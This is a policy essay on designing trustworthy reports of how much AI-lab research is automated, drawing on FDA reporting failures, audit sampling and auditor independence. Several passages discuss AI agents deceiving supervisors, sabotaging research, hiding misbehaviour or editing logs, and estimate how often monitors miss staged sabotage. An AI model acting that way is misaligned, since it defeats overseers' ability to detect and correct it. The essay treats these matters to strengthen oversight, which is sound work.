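Amodei's November outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), would do more about models that stay inside a lab. It proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and control over the pace of the whole industry. According to Stanton, a lab would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, so it could no longer avoid scrutiny by delaying a release. The lab would also have to disclose serious incidents and share the most sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.

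The embedded evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a lab's safety practices and risk controls. Anthropic already gives some evaluators such access voluntarily, but a legal requirement would prevent it from ending that access if it disliked their findings. The outline covers safety practices rather than research output, so whether evaluators could also check how much of a lab's research is done by AI would depend on how legislators defined their access.

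Some states may act before Congress. The Massachusetts Senate voted to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models, but Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, notes that the House version of the bill lacks this requirement and that the bill will expire unless the chambers agree by 5 January 2027. California legislators introduced several AI bills on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports two of them: AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, and SB 27, which would limit the share of computing power that labs can devote to AI research and development. California could hardly enforce that limit without knowing how each lab divides its computing power, so SB 27 would probably require labs to report at least one measure of research activity.

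Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected President Trump to veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now be willing to cooperate.

### Objections to mandatory reporting

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The worry is that large labs will help write rules that suit them and burden their competitors. The state laws partly address this by exempting smaller companies, such as a start-up with $50 million in revenue, from most of the duties. But large labs could also influence how regulators define terms. If a lab had persuaded regulators to count only fully autonomous research as automation,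 it could have reported zero in August 2026, when Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research. Amodei argues that no one should trust large technology firms to regulate themselves, because a single careless one could endanger the public. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't justify letting Anthropic draft them.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest labs. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year. If five labs split this equally, each would pay about $17 million. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a lab that earns $20 billion a year, but 3.4% for one that earns $500 million, so charging labs by size would be fairer.

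Underfunding the agency that evaluates models could make the rules useless. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework under which CAISI would evaluate models before release but could not block them. Developers could also go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, which an understaffed agency would often do. The institute also questioned whether about five frontier labs justify building a private industry of assessors, since government evaluators might be faster and more independent.

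Labs have a stronger objection that reports could leak their secrets, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's assessment. An office that held detailed accounts of every lab's research would also attract spies. California and New York both limit access to reports on internal use and exempt them from public records laws. Fist and colleagues argue that publishing most general technical measures would do little harm because leading labs in the United States and China already know them. They think the public interest in how companies automate research outweighs commercial sensitivity, but they would keep some details of new breakthroughs secret. Publication seems reasonable for a figure such as the share of experiments that AI designed, which reveals very little about how to design one. Confidential filing would protect all the information, but outside researchers couldn't check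 the reports, just as surgeons couldn't check the reports of stapler malfunctions that the FDA kept in a hidden database.

Critics also worry that the rules would slow American labs while Chinese ones catch up. In response, Amodei proposes combining regulation with strict controls on chip exports and on Chinese access to data centres abroad. The worry matters more for limits on the pace of research than for reporting, which takes some staff time but lets a lab continue its research.

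Governments could misuse the information too. An official who knew about a lab's unreleased models and recent incidents could threaten to publicise the incidents unless the company cooperated on something unrelated. The danger is greater if the government can also stop a lab from training or using a model, as Amodei proposes. He wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Fist and colleagues would avoid creating any regulatory body that is likely to be misused. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring reports without letting the agency that receives them halt research, but someone else would then have to act if a report revealed an emergency.

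## How a trustworthy report on automated AI research could be designed

A regulator that wanted labs to report how much of their research is done by AI, or a lab that wanted outsiders to believe its own figures, would have to decide how to produce the report. The cases so far suggest what could go wrong.

| Case | What went wrong | What exposed it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late device reports | Manufacturers sent about 14% of their reports late | Researchers compared dates in the FDA's public data | Little so far |
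| Surgical staplers | Most malfunction reports went into a database closed to the public | Journalists | The FDA released the files but kept other summary reporting |
| Ancure | The company filed about 6% of the reports it owed | Employees' anonymous letter | Guilty plea and $92.4 million in payments |
| Roche | Nobody had assessed about 80,000 reports | Routine inspection | Roche corrected the failures; the EU later tightened its rules on contractors |
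| Vioxx | An article left out three heart attacks | FDA data and documents from lawsuits | Merck withdrew the drug after a later trial |
| Antidepressants | Most failed trials stayed unpublished or appeared as successes | Researchers compared journals with the FDA's files | Companies must now register most trials and post results |
| Ranbaxy | The company invented test dates | A former employee | The FDA stopped reviewing applications that relied on one plant |
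| ASR hip | DePuy blamed surgeons for the implant's failures | Australia's joint registry | DePuy withdrew the implant |
| Anthropic's February survey | Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | METR, using non-public material | METR expected Anthropic to amend its report |
| Anthropic's August report | The public version was more definite than the private one | METR, using the private version | Anthropic later told investors it might soon reach its threshold |

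Only the late device reports were discovered through public data that the companies had submitted. Exposing the other failures took someone who worked at the company or who examined records that it had not published or did not control. The table may make these methods look more effective than they are, because it leaves out undiscovered failures. Still, it suggests that a lab cannot make its figures believable just by writing a better report.

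### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

Other writers have compared AI with medicine, mostly to argue about whether a government should approve models before release. In October, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell 2024) describes the FDA's method as mandatory testing and a veto. Companies pay for expensive trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. They also try to keep a good reputation with the agency, because most of their future profits depend on drugs it has not yet approved.

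A rule that only required reports would lack that pressure. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute says that in AI, rich technology firms can treat fines as a routine annual expense. In a separate list of insights from the same project, it counts the production of information, as well as safer products, among the main lessons of the FDA.

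The main argument against requiring approval is delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, who had said the government might release advanced models only once they were "proven safe". According to the article, the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after Europeans could get it, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The article also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. That comparison is a little unfair, since research and trials take up most of those years. But even the FDA's standard ten-month review would take up most of the life of such a model.

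This objection is serious for approval but weak for reporting, because a lab can keep working while it writes a report. Supporters of approval also have reasons to want reports first. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for taking approval of frontier models seriously, but lists work that governments should pursue before they attempt it. Better information also helps with both sides of a dilemma that Singer and colleagues describe, in which a government that acts early may entrench bad rules and one that waits may leave people exposed.

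### Where the medical comparison breaks down

A registry can count second hip operations because a patient has either had one or not, but automation is a matter of degree. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline counts as AI improving itself, and whether it counts if the agent also runs the experiments and selects the best results. Anyone who wants to ban self-improvement has to answer these questions, but a lab that only has to report can publish the share of work at every level from 0 to 5 and let readers decide which levels count. Incidents are easier to count, though someone still has to judge whether an agent deceived its supervisor or misunderstood her. Device makers make a similar judgement when they decide whether a pump may have contributed to a death, so the medical figures are less exact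 than they look.

The FDA deals with thousands of manufacturers, while perhaps five labs develop the most capable models. Carpenter and Ezell think having a few large firms probably makes regulation easier, because a regulator can keep track of them. An agency could inspect every leading lab several times a year, whereas the FDA inspects only a small fraction of trial sites. But researchers could see that three device makers sent over half of the late reports because they had about 3,000 companies to compare. With five labs, it would be harder to tell whether an unusual figure was false or reflected a different way of working. Publishing only an industry average would not protect secrets very well either. If five labs average 30% on some measure and one of them knows that its own figure is 20%, it can work out that the other four average 32.5%.

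Claude extracted the tasks for Anthropic's index and judged how far Claude had automated them, so the system being measured helped produce the measurement, which does not happen with a pacemaker's complaint file. A new version of Claude may rate similar work as more automated than the last version did, which would raise the index even if the research had not changed. The lab can test for this by keeping the old version and having both rate the same tasks. If the old version puts 26% of them at level 4 or above and the new one puts 31% there, about five percentage points of the next increase come from the change of judge. An agent might also hide its own misconduct, so the lab should not let agents edit the logs that inspectors will read.

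Publication can also do harm that has little parallel in medicine. A patent usually protects a drug after the company has disclosed the drug's structure, but a lab may have only secrecy to protect its research methods. Charnock and colleagues add that if one lab revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal research, its competitors might feel they had to speed up too.

Finally, a lab's internal models and methods change within months, whereas a drug stays the same molecule for decades. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their proposed measures would lag behind events and might change little when it mattered most. For example, if AI does 95% of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, the lab can move at most 20 times as fast as it did without AI. If AI then takes over half of the remaining work, its share rises only to 97.5%, but the limit doubles to 40 times.

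### A frozen task list and a registered plan

A lab could register its methods in advance, as drug companies register their trials, but its plan has to allow for research that keeps changing.

One solution is to freeze the task list for a year, then report results for both the old and new lists for one period when the list changes. Statisticians can do the same when they update the basket of goods in a price index. If AI led 60% of the work on a lab's old list and 45% on its new one in the last quarter of 2027, readers would know that the change of list caused the 15-point drop, and that some other change caused a later rise from 45% to 50% on the new list.

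The lab should also report what share of the work it sampled fits no task on the list. If that share grows from 3% to 25% during the year, the list is out of date. Some growth is likely, because automation creates new work, such as reading agents' logs.

Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting on internal models every 90 days, or sooner if a lab's use of them changes significantly. They prefer a regular report to a section in the documents that accompany a new product, because those documents could leave out research that did not contribute to it. The fixed deadline is the more dependable part, because a lab that decides for itself what counts as "significant" would have the kind of discretion that device makers have over malfunctions. A rule could instead name events that an auditor can date, such as the day most employees get access to a new model.

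The auditor's explicit duties should also include comparing the finished report with the plan and listing every departure from it, because leading medical journals have published many articles that disagreed with the trial registry.

### Choosing the figures

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures and discuss how practical and how sensitive each would be. Some would add little to a regular report. Labs already publish benchmark scores, staff have proved poor judges of their own speed, and the number of researchers could go either way as AI does more. Six of the others would be useful alongside an index of tasks:

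| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time, recorded by software | A shift from doing research to reviewing AI's work | It misses thinking and conversation away from the screen | Public, as broad averages |
| Computing power by activity | A shift towards running internal agents | More efficient models need less computing for the same work | Government; public in rounded form |
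| Computing as a share of research spending | Spending on machines growing faster than spending on staff | It also rises with chip prices or one large training run | Government; public as a range |
| Defects in AI's work, by amount of human review | Whether human review prevents mistakes | Reviewers may miss subtle defects, and labs may define them differently | Government |
| Agents' attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | A growing need for oversight | A low count may mean poor monitoring | Government; public descriptions of serious cases |
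| Actions that agents may take without approval | How much authority the lab has delegated | Staff may not follow the written rules | Public in outline |

The last column roughly follows Chan and colleagues' sensitivity ratings. They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. With so few labs, though, a total gives limited protection.

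The spending measure shows why a reader needs more than one figure. If a lab spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else, computing makes up 80% of its research budget. If chip prices double and nothing else changes, computing rises to $16 billion of an $18 billion budget, or 89%, with no additional automation. A reader who could also see how researchers spent their time would be less likely to mistake that increase for more automation.

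Chan and colleagues stress that no single measure tracks automation perfectly and that each can make up for weaknesses in the others. Several figures are also harder to fake than one. A lab that exaggerated AI's share of the work might have to explain why its agents used no more computing power than before and why its researchers still spent most of their time writing code.

Charnock and colleagues would put four disclosures first, and only one is a number, the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. Publishing it would be valuable, but a lab could raise it by counting a ten-second glance as a review. An auditor could discourage that by picking a few approved changes at random and asking the reviewers to explain them.

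### An officer who looks for missing incidents

A lab could name one person responsible for its reports, as European drug companies do. Roche had such an officer and still left reports of possible side effects unread, so the lab's officer should list every place where evidence of an incident might appear, including contractors' systems and staff chat channels, and look for new places each quarter. It would also help if the officer answered to the board and not to the head of research, whose work the reports describe.

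It is harder to decide when the reporting deadline should start for alerts that nobody has read. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and a person reads about 50. If every flag started a deadline, a regulator would probably receive mostly false alarms. But if the deadline started only when a person read the transcript, the lab could avoid reporting by leaving transcripts unread.

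A random sample would avoid both problems. Suppose the officer's staff read 500 of that week's unread transcripts and find two serious incidents. That suggests about 400 among all the unread transcripts, though the true number could easily be anywhere between 50 and 1,400. Even 50 would be alarming if the lab had reported only three.

The monitors will also miss some incidents. Chan and colleagues propose measuring how many by instructing a model to sabotage research in a controlled copy of the lab's systems and counting how often the monitors catch it. If they catch 40 of 50 staged attempts, they miss a fifth. A lab whose monitors had caught 120 real attempts could then estimate a true total of 150. The actual number might well be higher, because an agent that intends to deceive its supervisors may be more careful than one following a tester's instructions.

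### Keeping the source records

Nobody can check a lab's figures later unless the lab keeps its source records. These include the agents' logs, the code history, every task rating and a copy of the model that produced the ratings. California's rule on keeping unredacted documents covers much less.

Ranbaxy invented test dates, which is a reason to make the logs hard to rewrite. Software can give each log entry a digital fingerprint computed from its contents and the previous fingerprint, so altering one entry changes its fingerprint and every one after it. If the lab sends the regulator the last fingerprint of each day, the regulator can detect any later change to that day's log.

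The method cannot reveal events that the lab never logged. Covering a whole company is also much harder than covering one system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include tamper-evident logging across a company's infrastructure in the highest of their four assurance levels. In January 2026 they thought this level might be ready by late 2027 if companies and governments invested soon.

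### Checking 60 ratings and finding missing tasks

Suppose a lab has rated 15,000 tasks and 5% of the ratings are wrong. An auditor who checks 60 random ratings against the source records has a probability of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, of finding at least one error. If she finds none, she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%. Sixty checks take little work, and they would be enough even for a list ten times as long. But if only 1% of the ratings were wrong, she would find an error just 45% of the time, and she would need about 300 checks to raise that to 95%.

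The auditor would first need a definition of a wrong rating. Pairs of Anthropic's employees agreed only 35% of the time, so one auditor's disagreement with a rating would be weak evidence of an error. Two trained raters could independently apply written rules, and the auditor could count an error only when they agreed with each other and not with the lab. She should also record whether the errors tend to raise the headline figure.

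No matter how many ratings she checks, she will learn nothing about tasks the lab left off its list. Suppose the lab lists 1,000 equally weighted tasks, of which AI leads 260, and omits another 200 that people did largely by themselves. It would report 26% when the correct figure is 260 out of 1,200, or about 22%, and all 60 ratings she checked could still be right.

To find the omission, she would have to start from the work instead of the list. She could choose 60 pieces at random from staff calendars, messages and code changes, and check whether each is listed. A sixth of the work is missing from the list in this example, so her chance of finding all 60 listed would be (5/6)^60, or less than one in 50,000. She might catch some of the work that leaves no written trace by contacting randomly chosen employees at random times and asking what they had done in the past hour.

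The auditor would still need to search all the logs to find a single disastrous incident, and AI tools may make this practical. She should not rely only on a tool made by the lab she is auditing.

### A full version and a public version

Publishing everything could help rivals, but the FDA's closed database of stapler malfunctions shows the danger of telling only the regulator. A lab could give the government a full report and publish a redacted version. The lab would describe and explain each redaction, as California already requires for some documents. It would also state whether any conclusion depended on the redacted material.

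The auditor should read both versions and confirm that the public one expresses as much uncertainty as the full one. That rule would have barred Anthropic from telling the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of research while telling METR that it might have. This check has a partial precedent. Brundage and colleagues note that METR had already read an unredacted safety document and commented publicly on whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

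Redactions should also expire. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving some details to auditors and regulators at first and publishing them after a short delay. Research methods go out of date quickly, so many of the redacted details will soon stop being sensitive. A rule could require a lab to publish redacted material after a year unless it gives a new reason for keeping it secret.

To make the full reports less useful to spies, the government's copy could contain only the figures and the reasoning, while the source records stay at the lab, where inspectors can read them.

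Requiring a lab to publish the problems it finds might also discourage it from looking for them. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about rules on internal governance, and it applies equally to incident counts. The best answer is probably to require the measurements too, so that a lab cannot make its report look better by measuring less.

### Paying and choosing the auditor

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers unusually good evidence on auditors' independence. Industrial plants there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher.

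The researchers tested a different arrangement. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, the trial covered 473 plants and put 233 of them under new rules. Each of these plants was randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new rules reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were breaking the limit. The plants also cut their pollution.

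This is strong evidence that the old arrangement corrupted the audits, but the trial changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Some of these changes would transfer well to labs. A second team could repeat a random sample of an auditor's task ratings, as the agencies in Gujarat repeated measurements. Checking an estimate of acceleration would be harder, because honest experts with the same data may disagree. Random assignment would also achieve less where only a few organisations can do the work.

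METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, so money is not its main difficulty either. It depends on the company for access, so a central fund would help only if the law also guaranteed auditors access to the records. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of payment, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but do not recommend one because there is little evidence on how well they work. They also want waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors.

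The question became more urgent in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) compares labs that fund their own evaluators with the companies that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that no AI company's money influence the definition of "safe" or "tested", and that labs pay for shared testing equipment instead. The same division would suit reports on automated research, because whoever defines "leads" can change a report's headline finding more than any auditor could.

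### When misreporting would pay

A lab that cared only about money would report honestly if

chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects the falsehood × penalty > gain from misreporting

Suppose a false figure would save a lab $50 million by helping it avoid a restriction. An auditor examines that figure in half of the lab's reports and would detect the falsehood 40% of the time, so the lab has a 20% chance of getting caught. To deter the lab, the penalty must exceed $250 million. California's maximum of $1 million would be far too small even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum for a lab with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million, which would be large enough if it applied to the figure and the lab expected to pay all of it. If there were no chance of an audit, no penalty would be large enough unless someone else might expose the lab.

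Employees can raise the chance of detection. If there is also an independent 30% chance that an employee will expose the falsehood, the lab escapes detection 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time, and the penalty needed to deter it falls from $250 million to about $114 million. Protecting whistleblowers may therefore be a cheaper deterrent than adding inspectors, although a lab that knows this may tell fewer people how it produced the figure.

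The condition assumes that a lab weighs its decisions carefully as a single actor, but the manager who makes a figure look better may have left before any fine arrives. It also doesn't cover negligence, which may be more common than fraud. The penalty should be much lower for errors that a lab reports before anyone else finds them, so that the lab keeps looking for its own mistakes.

A regulator might gain more by threatening to withdraw its trust, as the FDA does when it stops reviewing applications from a company it no longer trusts. An AI regulator without a veto has no applications to hold up, but it could stop letting a lab rate its own tasks and propose its own redactions, and make it pay for a year of outside measurement. It could also tell readers to treat the lab's other figures as unverified. These penalties could take effect in weeks.

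### Comparing three packages

These parts could form a voluntary scheme, in which labs invite an outside evaluator, or a legal duty backed by inspectors. The illustrative costs below assume five labs and $500,000 a year for each specialist. METR's autumn assessment took about half a person-year, so two such assessments a year at each lab would take about five person-years across the five labs. The inspection scheme assumes ten inspectors for each lab.

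| | Voluntary reports | Reports with an invited evaluator | Mandatory reports with inspection powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of outside checks | None | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| Would it catch a change of definition? | Yes, if the lab registers a plan | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong task ratings? | No | Probably | Probably |
| A public summary more definite than the evidence? | No | Yes, if the evaluator sees both versions | Yes |
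| Work left off the task list? | No | Only if the lab opens its records | Probably |
| Unreported incidents? | Only if an employee speaks up | Only if the lab opens its logs | Often |
| Deliberate falsification? | Only if an employee speaks up | Unlikely | Sometimes |
| Could the lab stop reporting? | Yes | Yes | Not legally |

Every package would also impose costs on labs. Charnock and colleagues expect most of these to come at the start, when a lab inventories its internal models and sets up procedures. Later reports could draw on documents that labs already produce.

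Charnock and colleagues also think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because a published statement creates a record that regulators can use if it later proves false. This is a fair argument for voluntary reports about things that eventually become visible, such as the abilities of a model the lab later releases. It is much less convincing for the share of research that AI led in a given month, because nobody may ever be able to prove that figure false if the lab has deleted its logs.

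An invited evaluator can do considerably more. Brundage and colleagues describe a "moderate" level of assurance, in which auditors spend months with a company, interview staff across departments and repeat some of its tests. They think such audits can detect carelessness and selective use of favourable results, but are less likely to detect fraud. METR's autumn assessment was similar in its length and use of interviews, though METR did not run the unreleased models itself. Invited evaluations need no new law, so labs could expand them immediately. But a lab can still stop cooperating when the evaluator is about to find something.

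Inspection powers would remove that option. $25 million is less than a third of the $84 million a year that Fist and colleagues want for CAISI, and they also want CAISI to place staff inside the labs. Finding qualified people may be harder than finding the money. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that the necessary expertise has become concentrated in private companies, which could easily outbid a government for staff. The FDA has struggled to fill its inspection posts even without such competition.

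A weak inspection agency could be worse than a good evaluator invited by the lab, because readers might trust figures that nobody competent had examined. Legal powers also achieve little if an agency does not use them, as the FDA's record on missing trial results shows. For the next year or two, METR or a similar group would probably find more errors than a new agency.

A government could introduce the parts in stages. It could begin by requiring labs to register their methods and keep their logs, which would cost little and need few inspectors. An inspector hired in 2028 could check a figure from 2027 only if the lab had kept the records behind it.
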